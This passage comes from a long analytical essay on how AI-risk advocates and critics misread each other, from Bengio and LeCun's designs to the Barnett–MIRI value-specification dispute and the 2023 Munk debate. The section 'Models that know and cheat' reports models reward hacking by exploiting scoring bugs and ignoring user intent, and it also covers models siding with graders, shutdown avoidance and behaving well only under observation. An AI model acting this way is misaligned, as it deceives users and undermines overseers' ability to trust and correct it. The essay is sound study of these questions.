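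LeCun had some basis for his reading. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) had proposed separating an AI's understanding of the world completely from any goals. His "Scientist AI" would estimate how probable a statement is and, like the laws of physics, would have no preference about outcomes. But Bengio meant the separation to remove goals that nobody had chosen. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported in April that his complaint about present systems is that they have goals "that we did not put in".

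Others had formed the same impression as LeCun. In May, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Bengio whether the whole idea was that the system would not be an agent. Bengio said he could have communicated it better. He had talked mostly about the predictor, which has no goals, because it comes first. It could soon serve as a guardrail for existing agents by estimating the harm a proposed action might do. The next step is to build an agent out of it. The predictor would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would choose actions based on those estimates.

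That is much closer to LeCun's design than he supposed. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) proposed a machine that predicts the results of its actions and looks for a plan with a low total cost, which combines the cost of failing at the task with guardrail costs. In both designs, people supply the goal and the safety condition, and the machine searches for actions that satisfy them. By 2026 LeCun was calling the guardrails constraints that the system *must* obey. A true constraint is stronger than a penalty, because the value of completing a task, such as fetching coffee, can never outweigh it.

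Bengio still worries that a capable planner that searches through enough actions will find some that its guardrail wrongly passes as safe, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. He made the same objection to LeCun's discriminator in 2019. He proposes having the predictor also estimate its own uncertainty, and rejecting any action for which it is unsure. A coffee robot built this way would estimate how likely it is that locking the kitchen door interferes with the off switch. If the predictor had never assessed doors for this risk, its estimate would have to indicate that it was uncertain.

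## The 2023 dispute over what the advocates had predicted

LeCun's guardrails and Bengio's predictor both depend on a machine that can distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do this quite well in conversation. It could predict what people would want in most everyday situations, and it usually carried out requests as the user meant them. Some readers of the old arguments concluded that the advocates had been wrong about instructions, which reopened the quarrel between Loosemore and Bensinger.

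### What Barnett claimed

The most careful version came from the LessWrong writer Matthew Barnett, whose *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) began with a deliberate caricature of the debate so far. In this caricature, critics said MIRI had expected machines to lack common sense, and GPT-4 had plenty. MIRI's people answered that they had only doubted whether a machine would *care* about human values, never whether it would understand them. Barnett agreed with MIRI about this, and in a note at the top of his post he asks readers not to come away thinking that MIRI expected machines to misunderstand human values.

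Barnett's complaint was about value specification, the problem of getting a function that takes a description of any outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. Engineers can inspect such a function and connect it to other software, whereas a machine that only understands what people value may lie about it or say nothing. Barnett thought MIRI had expected the function to be hard to get, and that GPT-4 showed it was easier than that. He predicted that people would soon be able to ask a successor of GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and use the answers as a "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

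He did not say that this made AI safe. Getting a system to pursue what the function recommends is a separate problem, often called inner alignment, and he was unsure how hard it was. He pointed out that people can fail to do what you want because your instructions leave out part of it, or because they don't want to obey. He argued that MIRI had expected trouble from both causes and should now expect less from faulty instructions.

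### Three replies

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Anyone who read the opposite into his old essays, he said, had "arrived at a contradiction" and should start over. He explained that he had written about the hidden complexity of wishes because all of that complexity has to go into the machine's preferences, and putting it into the machine's predictions is not enough. He compared GPT-4's skill to smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be used in such a machine but are no reason to expect that anyone can build it. He added that nobody at MIRI had foreseen GPT-4, so the old essays lacked the disclaimers that might have prevented the misreading.

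Barnett replied that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rejecting, and quoted the parts of his post where he had disclaimed it. He guessed that Yudkowsky was answering "a stock character" who stood for everyone who had made the bad argument. He sympathized, because he had seen many people misrepresent Yudkowsky on social media.

Nate Soares of MIRI started with the same claim. He quoted the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. When Barnett repeated that he had not said otherwise, Soares thanked him and apologised for making him repeat himself. Soares then tried to work out what Barnett did mean, and noticed that in one attempt he had again attributed to Barnett the claim Barnett had disowned.

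Bensinger called it "a weirdly common misunderstanding" that MIRI's argument depended on machines being bad at language. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to handle language so well so early. After Barnett distinguished an explicit function from mere understanding, Bensinger saw why the distinction mattered to Barnett, but said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. This reply addressed Barnett's claim and can be checked against the old texts.

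### What the old texts say

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until the future its user described comes about. You want your mother out of a burning building, so you ask for her to be farther from its centre, and the device can grant this by throwing her out. It also has a button to press if you regret the result, and it avoids futures in which you press it. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes you. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, objecting that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to misunderstand human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. He is right that the story is not a forecast of what machines will understand, but it does illustrate how hard it is to state a wish completely, which was Barnett's subject.

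Both sides cited MIRI's technical research agenda. It supports Yudkowsky because it says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would still not be good enough. It points out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly object to contraceptives. The agenda also supports Barnett, because it says that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks. It concludes that machines will have to learn what people value, as programs learn to recognise cats from pictures although nobody can write down the rule. MIRI had therefore named the general kind of solution that Barnett thought he saw in GPT-4. However, Soares had warned in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

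The talks are evidence of how much weight MIRI gave to the problem. In 2016 Yudkowsky explained why people should expect alignment to be hard by telling a fable about programmers who give an AI a faulty objective, which it optimises with disastrous results. In 2017 Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse sets a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI, and the first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He said most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and making sure that the system really optimises the resulting objective, a view that is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's recollection.

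One commenter in the thread defended the cauldron story as an example of how people struggle, even for a small task, to define a ranking of outcomes that a machine could pursue to the limit without doing serious harm. In this account, the broom doesn't misunderstand the word "fill". This is a fair reading of Soares, but it is still a claim about specification.

Barnett's favourite quotation came from Arbital, a site that explained MIRI's ideas. The passage describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value", and says that having one "probably solves the whole problem". As Barnett argued, this shows that MIRI had thought such a function very important. But "the whole problem" may mean only the problem of identifying values, which is what the passage is about. Such a function would also do far more than a chatbot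 that evaluates a paragraph, because it could evaluate a complete description of the universe.

| Question | What MIRI's writers had said by 2017 | What GPT-4 added |
|---|---|---|
| Will a superintelligence understand what people want? | Yes | Much of this understanding came long before superintelligence, earlier than they expected |
| Can people give a machine a usable statement of what they want? | This is hard, and machines will probably have to learn it | For ordinary cases described in words, largely yes |
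| Will the machine pursue it? | Not just because it understands it | Usually, in ordinary use |

Barnett was therefore right that MIRI had presented specification as a major difficulty, often with stories in which the specification went wrong. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger were right that they had never predicted an ignorant superintelligence, but Barnett had already granted this in the post they were answering.

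### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader of the whole discussion thought the participants were using two definitions of "values". Barnett and most commenters meant the values you discover by asking people what they care about and what they would do in various situations, which you can get from GPT-4 or from a stranger. MIRI meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought it all through, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. The reader thought that working this out would take new moral ideas, and so would be about as hard as making original discoveries in science.

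As evidence, the reader cited a passage Yudkowsky had written in 2008. In it, he says that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain and would have to argue at length to settle them. So no set of examples labelled by people can contain all the answers.

Barnett agreed that this was Yudkowsky's ultimate aim. But MIRI had advised people to begin with a more modest machine that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. According to Arbital, this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Barnett thought GPT-4 was clear progress on the modest version, since it could tell what a user wanted from a task and ask when it was unsure. He also quoted Yudkowsky's later statement that he was demanding only a machine that would almost certainly not kill everyone, rather than one with perfect values.

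Soares wrote that a machine doesn't have to be very wise to know that you should call for help when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part was instead finding concepts that are still worth pursuing when a powerful system optimises for them. He didn't think ordinary people could do that either, at least directly, so a machine that judges as well as they do would not have solved the problem.

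Suppose a language model gives plans sensible scores from 0 to 10, except that one plan in every 1,000 is a bad one whose wording earns it an 11. Someone who asks about a single plan has a 0.1% chance of being misled. An agent that scores 5,000 plans and carries out the highest-scoring one has a 99.3% chance of encountering at least one of these bad plans, in which case it will choose a bad plan. The scoring function is equally accurate in both cases, but searching for the highest score makes its errors dangerous.

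Barnett did not think such errors had to be fatal. He expected that checking a plan would usually be easier than inventing one, and that people could check plans with the help of tools that had no goals of their own. He thought the general strategy of using a language model's judgements to train a capable agent had a better than even chance of producing safe human-level AI. He agreed that superintelligence would require more, because a human-level statement of our values might contain strange flaws that only extreme optimisation would expose.

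GPT-4 also changed the expected order of events. In his genie post, Bensinger had assumed that programmers must write a machine's goals before any machine is wise enough to advise them. GPT-4 could advise them but was too weak to take over the world. In a later review on the page with Barnett's post, the reviewer called this the real change since 2007. Back then, the reviewer and others had thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill us first. Yudkowsky allowed that language models were a small piece of good news, but he thought the success of deep learning was much worse news, because nobody can read a network's goals from its internal numbers.

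### Does it matter that values are complicated?

In October 2024 Barnett returned to the argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. He wrote that if a language model can judge outcomes, engineers don't have to get all the complexity of human values into an AI. They only have to make the AI care about the model's verdict, which he said takes a very short instruction. Yudkowsky answered that the model has to physically exist somewhere, so the AI might seize control of it, as with the reward button discussed in the comments on Bensinger's 2013 post.

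Another commenter argued that the case for pessimism had never depended much on complexity. If specifying what we want takes *N* yes-or-no choices, and nobody can influence how they come out, the chance of getting them all right is 1 in 2<sup>*N*</sup>. With only 40 choices, far too few to specify human values, the chance is less than one in a trillion. A builder with no control over a machine's goals will therefore fail even with a simple target, but one with enough control may succeed with a complicated one. This is a good argument, and it returns the dispute to whether training gives builders that control.

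Bensinger thought training gave trainers much less control over a machine's preferences than over its beliefs. He argued that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because the machine's predictions fail, but that a machine can be excellent at astrophysics without caring about people. A reader replied that trainers can bite back too. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, a bad preference is penalised as much as a false belief. Bensinger answered with Bostrom's point that a machine with some other goal can gain by behaving well while people are watching, so training wouldn't change that goal. The reader is right about preferences that show in behaviour trainers can judge, but Bensinger's objection holds for the rest.

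There was also a more technical reason to doubt that GPT-4's knowledge was reassuring. A better model of the world makes it easier for a machine to represent what people want, but also everything else it might pursue. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra yes-or-no choice needed to specify a goal halves the odds that the machine ends up with it. For a machine with a crude model of the world, specifying "what the user wants" takes 1,000 choices and "what the grader rewards" takes 998. For one with a detailed model, the numbers are 12 and 10. What the user wants has become much easier to specify, but what the grader rewards is still four times as likely to end up as the goal.

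### What the genie doesn't care about

Part of the confusion came from the title of Bensinger's 2013 post, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". In 2023 people quoted it to mean that a model might understand an instruction but not want to follow it. Barnett reread the post and took it to describe a machine that cares a great deal about the objective it was given, but not about what its makers meant by it. The text mostly supports him, since Bensinger traces the disaster to what the programmers failed to understand when they wrote the objective. One commenter complained that, if so, the title was misleading, and that the argument assumed a hand-written objective, which language models don't have.

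On either reading, a machine that understands what people want may still not do it. The readings differ about why, and so about what GPT-4 could be evidence for. If the problem is a badly written objective, a model that can state what people want helps in writing a better one, but a better objective may change nothing if the machine never adopts it.

Another researcher in the thread asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. Vojta Kovarik, despite siding with MIRI, replied that current models do care about our preferences. Kovarik wrote that the important question is whether powerful models will care *robustly*, which means having no competing aims, behaving well in new situations, and continuing to do so when they optimise much harder. Kovarik would have been persuaded by a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without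 separate filters.

Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett which goal he wanted an agent to learn from a language model that graded its work. The agent could aim for a high grade by any means, including tampering with the grader. It could aim for whatever the grader would approve of when working normally. Or it could aim to be honest and helpful. By Kokotajlo's account, Barnett chose the second. Kokotajlo objected that such an agent might read about a harmful piece of text that fools the grader, and then produce it even though nobody was grading it any more. All three goals lead to much the same behaviour while the grader works well and nobody can fool it, so trainers can't tell them apart just by watching ordinary training.

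### Models that know and cheat

Evidence about the difference between knowing and acting came from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its user did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports how models behaved on tasks scored by code. Models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the task set-up, and got impossibly high scores without solving the problem.

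METR considered and rejected the idea that the models had misunderstood the users. The models showed that they knew users did not want this behaviour, and they disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them. This is close to what Bensinger had described in 2013. It also fits Barnett's account of specification, because the models could correctly state which solutions the user would reject, though this knowledge did not stop them from cheating.

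The models' answers are weaker evidence about their goals. A model may have learned to condemn cheating from one part of its training and to cheat from another, without ever comparing the two. Some models may also have understood the assignment as getting a high score, much as Palisade's models may have understood the shutdown as an obstacle. But such confusion can't explain all these cases. Another test gave five models four scenarios adapted from METR's and Palisade's work. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

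METR's examples come from tasks that rewarded cheating, so they don't show how often models cheat in everyday use. A year after writing his post, Barnett said he had been careless with his wording and restated his claim as one about behaviour. He wrote that language models *usually* carry out instructions as the user meant them, and do not follow them literally to some terrible extreme. METR's findings are compatible with that. The models that cheated correctly interpreted what their instructions meant but did not act on it, unlike the genies in old stories, who take wishes too literally.

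### Siding with the grader

A model that exploits a scoring bug might be trying to satisfy the grader or just repeating a trick that worked in training. To investigate, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI needed cases in which the grader rewarded something other than what the people the model was supposed to serve wanted. These cases are rare in ordinary training because developers try to build graders that reward what users want.

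In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs to create a conflict between what its grader wanted and what its users or developers wanted. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, taught each version about the conflict, and observed whose preference it followed. In a hypothetical case, a model might learn that graders prefer answers with a table and users prefer answers without one. If it adds the table, it is following the grader's preference, and the researchers don't have to guess whether it understood the user, because they have just taught it what the user wants.

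Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. All of them came from the same training run, so the most likely explanation is the additional reinforcement learning, not a difference in design. This makes the comparison more informative than one between models from different companies. The result is also relevant to one of Kovarik's conditions, because these versions had an aim that competed with serving people, and more training strengthened it.

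The experiment covered one run of one model, and companies give models safety training before release. It is still unclear whether such training removes a preference for the grader or only hides it. Højmark and colleagues also put the conflicting beliefs into the model, and a model that had worked out on its own what its grader wanted might act differently. Preferring a grader's wishes to a user's is also very different from trying to take control of anything.

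Even so, these results resolve part of the dispute between Loosemore and Bensinger. Loosemore expected that a machine built from a network of weak associations would do what people meant if it was clever enough to understand them. Models of roughly that kind now understand requests well and sometimes knowingly do something else, as Bensinger said a machine could. But Loosemore also predicted that engineers would see such behaviour long before a machine was dangerous, and they did see it. It is still unclear whether they can fix it, and whether more capable models will side with the grader more often or just conceal it better.

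The answer also matters for Barnett's strategy, which uses one model's judgements to train another. An agent that learns to seek its grader's approval will serve people only as long as the grader's judgements match what people want. In the example with 5,000 plans, the two stopped matching once the agent searched hard enough.

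## What the misreadings have in common and where they came from

In all eight exchanges, somebody answered a claim that the other side hadn't made. Most of the slips turned on a word or two.

| Exchange | One side's claim | What the other side heard | Word or premise behind the slip | Did they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and the Singularity Institute, 2010–12 | Goertzel: nobody has shown that disaster is likely | An intelligent machine can't have a stupid goal | "Stupid"; possible goals taken for likely ones | Mostly. Muehlhauser granted that nobody had published a formal argument |
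| Loosemore and Bensinger, 2012–15 | Advocates: a machine can understand a request and have no goal of granting it | The machine thinks its own reasoning can't fail | "I don't care" | Partly. Loosemore agreed that MIRI didn't expect this |
| Searle and Bostrom, 2014 | Bostrom: a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could destroy us | The machine will bear us malice | "Motivation" | No |
| Pinker and MIRI on Edge, 2014–15 | Advocates: nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources | A smart machine will crave power | "Take over" | Not on Edge. By 2020 Pinker could state the argument |
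| Cegłowski, Kelly and Chiang, 2016–17 | Bostrom: skill at choosing means can serve almost any end | A machine with good judgment might still make paperclips | "Intelligence" | Partly. Later philosophers separated the two senses but still disagreed |
| Pinker and Russell, 2018–20 | Russell: people will leave something out of a machine's objective | Engineers will give an all-powerful machine one silly goal and never test it | "Intelligent" | Partly, in a two-hour conversation |
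| LeCun and Russell, 2014–19 | Russell: a machine with a task has a reason to avoid shutdown | Somebody will build in a survival instinct | "Self-preservation" | Mostly. LeCun ended by saying what still divided them |
| Barnett and MIRI, 2023 | Barnett: a usable statement of human values is easier to get than MIRI expected | MIRI expected machines to misunderstand human values | "Human values" | Mostly. Soares apologised, and Bensinger saw the distinction |

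Critics did most of the misreading, but advocates misread Goertzel and Barnett. They also did not address parts of other critics' arguments, such as Pinker's point about safeguards and Chiang's about insight. Critics tended to read claims about what a machine would do as claims about what it would feel or wish. Advocates tended to treat objections about engineering or likelihood as beginners' mistakes that they had already answered many times.

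People corrected their misreadings mainly when they could reply to each other several times, in a dialogue, a comment thread or a long podcast. Searle's review led only to printed letters, and he never addressed Bostrom's argument. But clearing up a misreading seldom ended the disagreement. LeCun and Russell understood each other fairly well by the end of their thread but still disagreed about how hard it is to build a safe machine.

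### Everyday words

The advocates took "intelligence", "goal", "drive" and "values" from ordinary speech and gave them narrower meanings. A critic who didn't notice would read the papers easily but misunderstand them.

Russell ran into trouble with the word "intelligence" again in February 2021, when he debated Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, on a podcast. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion called "the quest for true AI" one of the great existential risks of our time. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a blog post about the episode, reports that Mitchell argued that a machine must understand what we mean by incomplete instructions to deserve being called truly intelligent. Pinker had said much the same to Russell eight months earlier. The word "true" in the motion probably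 made the problem worse, because it encourages arguments about which machines qualify.

The phrase "common sense" causes similar trouble because it covers both sides of Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the problem in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), after Mitchell had taken part in a second debate on the subject. It's common sense that mice are smaller than elephants, and also that it's bad to murder your friend and take his things. A capable sociopath knows both facts, but the second doesn't affect what he does.

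### Musk, Hawking and *The Terminator*

Many people learned of the argument through Elon Musk. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, for *The New York Times*, that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in November 2014 so that Zuckerberg's Facebook colleagues could talk him out of this view. LeCun attended the dinner, which took place one day after MIRI published its reply to the Edge commenters.

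Metz summarized Musk's fears as the idea that machines smarter than us "could turn against us", and referred readers to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001*. "Turn against" suggests a servant who comes to hate his master. Metz also mentioned, in half a sentence, that Hawking and Bill Gates were concerned about machines more intelligent than people, but gave no reason for their concern.

Yet the article also contains a good example of the advocates' real argument. OpenAI had trained a program to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. The program was pursuing the objective its makers had written down, which wasn't quite what they wanted. Russell kept describing this problem, but Metz presented the program as an example of how unpredictable AI is. A reader could finish the article remembering the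 films and never learn that the advocates had an argument about objectives.

Second-hand reports do less to explain misreadings by critics who had met the advocates in person. LeCun, Bostrom and Musk attended a private conference on AI risk at Asilomar in California in January 2017, along with Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Two years later, LeCun's essay still left out instrumental convergence, by his own account because he thought it unimportant. Talking face to face did not always help either. In March 2018, Rodney Brooks debated the podcaster Sam Harris at a conference in Palm Springs. When Harris warned that an arms race might leave too little time to make superintelligence safe, Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up," and Harris replied that he would take that personally if it made sense.

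Critics also had some reason to distrust alarming stories. In a June 2023 interview with Rudyard Griffiths for the Canadian outlet The Hub, Mitchell discussed a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to get past a test designed to keep out bots. She had looked into it and found that a person had suggested using such a worker and had typed everything in. Someone who had seen a few reports like that fail under scrutiny might reasonably expect the rest of the case for AI risk to fail too.

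### Did anyone hold the dominance argument?

Pinker and LeCun did not invent the view that intelligence brings a desire for power. Hillis wrote in 2015 that thinking machines would be hungry for power, and the idea was already old. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a catastrophe he called "the dominance of the machine". Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* takes him to mean that capable machines may question human control, try to reverse it and then dominate us. But Wiener's phrase describes an outcome, and a machine could dominate us without wanting to.

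When Griffiths interviewed him in 2023, LeCun conflated wanting to dominate with ending up dominant. Explaining where he differed from Hinton, he mentioned a "desire for dominance" together with the idea that an intelligent system is bound to dominate. He said he did not believe in "this concept" at all, and that it wasn't even true of people, since the smartest are generally not the ones who want to lead. That is a fair reason to doubt that intelligence makes anyone ambitious. It is a weaker guide to whether a much more capable machine would end up in control, because politicians and professors differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap Hinton was worried about.

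The advocates' comparisons with other species encouraged the confusion, though Tegmark used one carefully in his interview with Griffiths. People cut down rainforest to make money, he said, and drove some of the species living there extinct "as a by-product". The people in this example had no desire to rule over those species.

Others were less careful. In the comments on his *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Karl von Wendt told a sceptic that the smartest people may not always be in power, "but the smartest species on earth definitely is". He added that instrumental goals, including seeking power, were "a logical necessity for any rational agent". Bostrom had claimed only that many intelligent agents were likely to pursue such goals. Anyone who learned about the argument from this comment would think it was that intelligence leads to a pursuit of power, which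 is very close to the view Pinker attacked.

Comparing AI with our own species usefully shows what greater ability lets one group do to another, whatever its motives. But humans evolved ambition, so the comparison brings back the trait that the advocates wanted to leave out. Comparisons with conquered peoples are worse, because conquerors usually did want to rule. Pinker introduced the "Robopocalypse" in his book by mentioning both animals and weaker societies. He was therefore answering an argument that some people made and many others seemed to be making, but for several years he mistakenly treated it as the main one.

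### How many researchers knew the argument?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and surveyed the 111 who replied, all with experience in machine learning and about two thirds of them academics. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Because the survey groups those last two answers together, the share who had heard of the idea could be anywhere from 37% to 100%, though Field's abstract states that just 21% "had heard of" it.

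People who knew the term were less likely to think that others exaggerate the risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field was doing the work, so they both knew the terminology and were worried about the risks.

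The survey also shows how easily the same words can express two different views. Field asked whether "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 51% agreed, but the question can't separate two reasons for agreeing. Some respondents may have accepted Omohundro's argument that survival helps with nearly any goal. Others may have expected machines to develop a desire for control, as in the stories Russell complained about in 2014, in which evil intent simply emerges.

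Field also asked respondents for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", using Bostrom's term, and that current language models have no motivations of their own. Like Pinker a decade earlier, this respondent saw the independence of intelligence and motives as a reason to worry less.

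A better test of Field's suggestion is to explain the argument to researchers and see what they say. Vael Gates did this in February and March 2022 when interviewing 97 researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that 76% had heard of AI safety in some form and 41% of AI alignment. Gates presented the interviewees with the instrumental argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is dangerous.

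The researchers were divided on whether the argument was valid. Those who rejected it mostly said that nobody would give an AI an objective that caused this problem, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch and prevent it. LeCun had made both objections in 2019. These objections address the argument itself, so many researchers would probably remain unconvinced even if everyone understood it. Misreading wasted a lot of time in the 2010s, but it was not the main reason the two sides disagreed.

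### Five minutes or a conversation

Edge gave its commenters 500 words, and MIRI guessed that most of them had not had time to read Bostrom. Five hundred words is enough to state the orthogonality thesis or object to it, but hardly enough to set out the other side's premises and say which of them seem doubtful, as Goertzel did in 2010.

Field's survey tested an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short text from the same conversation. Participants spent about five minutes reading one of four passages, which included this excerpt and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four, but none of the passages clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

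The interviews seem to have had more effect. Five or six months later, 51% of Gates's participants said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates asked 58 participants whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, which inflates that last figure. People also find it easier to tell a friendly interviewer that a talk affected them than to give a different answer on a questionnaire. Even with those allowances, the contrast fits the history of the eight exchanges. In a conversation, people can find out which premise the other person doubts instead of having to guess, as they do when writing an essay.

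### Ready answers

Advocates had their own reason for misreading critics. By the 2010s, they had heard the same objections for years and had good answers to them. When Barnett made an unfamiliar point about value specification, Yudkowsky and Soares both first answered a familiar one, and Soares did so again after Barnett corrected him.

Sociologists have described the setting in which people learned these answers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four things that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, follows the forums,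 and takes a job building language models while spending evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums.

A student like that would meet Bostrom's argument, the usual objections and the usual replies all in one place, and might never hear an objection from somebody who believed it. Ahmed and colleagues did not study whether members of the community misread their critics, so this is only a likely explanation of the misreadings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly complains that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. One of those strengths is review by referees who don't share the researcher's assumptions.

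The Ahmed paper's main point was about forums like LessWrong. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the first commenter had trouble finding "the actual main takeaway" and recommended shorter paragraphs.

Stock replies are often right, and critics did repeat the same argument. Loosemore, Pinker and Mitchell all argued from what a truly intelligent machine would understand, and Bensinger's 2013 reply answers all three on that point. Loosemore also claimed that engineers would notice a badly behaved machine during testing. Bensinger's reply does not answer that claim, and someone who stops listening at the familiar argument will miss it.

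### The Munk debate

By June 2023, millions of people had used ChatGPT, and the two sides had had nine years since Edge to learn each other's arguments. In a debate in Toronto on 22 June, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it doesn't.

Much of the old confusion remained in the interviews that Griffiths recorded before the debate. He said he found it incomprehensible that an AI would want to harm us, since it couldn't dislike the way somebody had looked at it across a bar. Bengio answered with the instrumental argument and added that a machine trying to survive may need to control its surroundings, including us. LeCun said that people would build machines with "no desire for domination whatsoever" and repeated the orangutan example from his 2019 essay. Mitchell said that the systems of 2023 "have no desires"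 and are tools, which is close to Searle's objection, but she declined to predict the next 500 years.

In the same interview, LeCun called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would still be unsafe if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried, because he expected designs that people could control to replace them within five years. His remarks could have made for a better debate, because he and Bengio agreed that one route to advanced AI was dangerous and disagreed about whether anyone would take it. Three and a half years later, the leading companies are still taking that route.

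The audience saw six-minute opening statements, short rebuttals and about 40 minutes of discussion. Agreement with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell on that three-point swing. The vote is weak evidence that the winners argued better. The voting system failed at the end, so people had to vote later by email, and nobody reported how many did. A small swing also tends to favour whichever side starts with fewer supporters. If one in ten people in each camp had changed sides, the 67% would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending at 63.6%, even though both teams had been equally persuasive.

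Byrnes, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, listed several ways the speakers had talked past each other. For example, they used the word "threat" differently. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to admit the threat so that they would solve it. Similarly, because fire departments and building codes usually keep fires from spreading through cities, someone could call fire either a minor danger or a serious one under good control, and mean the same thing. The speakers also kept drifting from whether the threat exists to how soon it might arrive, what governments should do about it, and whether it distracts from AI's present harms.

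Byrnes thought his real dispute with LeCun was technical. LeCun believed he knew in outline how to build an obedient human-level AI, and Byrnes thought LeCun's design would produce machines that pursued their own interests. They could disagree about this without misreading each other.

Von Wendt's account of the debate also shows the advocates' habit. His table of the speakers' positions includes whether each accepts the orthogonality thesis, although he noted that nobody had mentioned it by name. For LeCun he wrote, "No, intelligence is generally beneficial". But LeCun had written in 2019 that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which is compatible with intelligence usually doing good. For Mitchell he wrote that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand what we really want, but that claim is about understanding and doesn't by itself conflict with the thesis.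 Advocates could be misread too. Von Wendt listed Bengio's 10–50% estimate for superhuman AI as an estimate of the risk of extinction, and Bengio corrected him in the comments.

Von Wendt had called the orthogonality thesis "obviously true" and seemed to think that settled something. In the comments, one reader also raised the objection that Goertzel had made 13 years earlier. The reader thought the thesis was almost certainly true but gave hardly any reason to expect a disaster, because it means only that such machines are possible.

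### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Bostrom had argued about what could happen. The book makes the stronger claim that Goertzel had asked the Singularity Institute to support, and a reviewer can fairly ask whether it succeeds.

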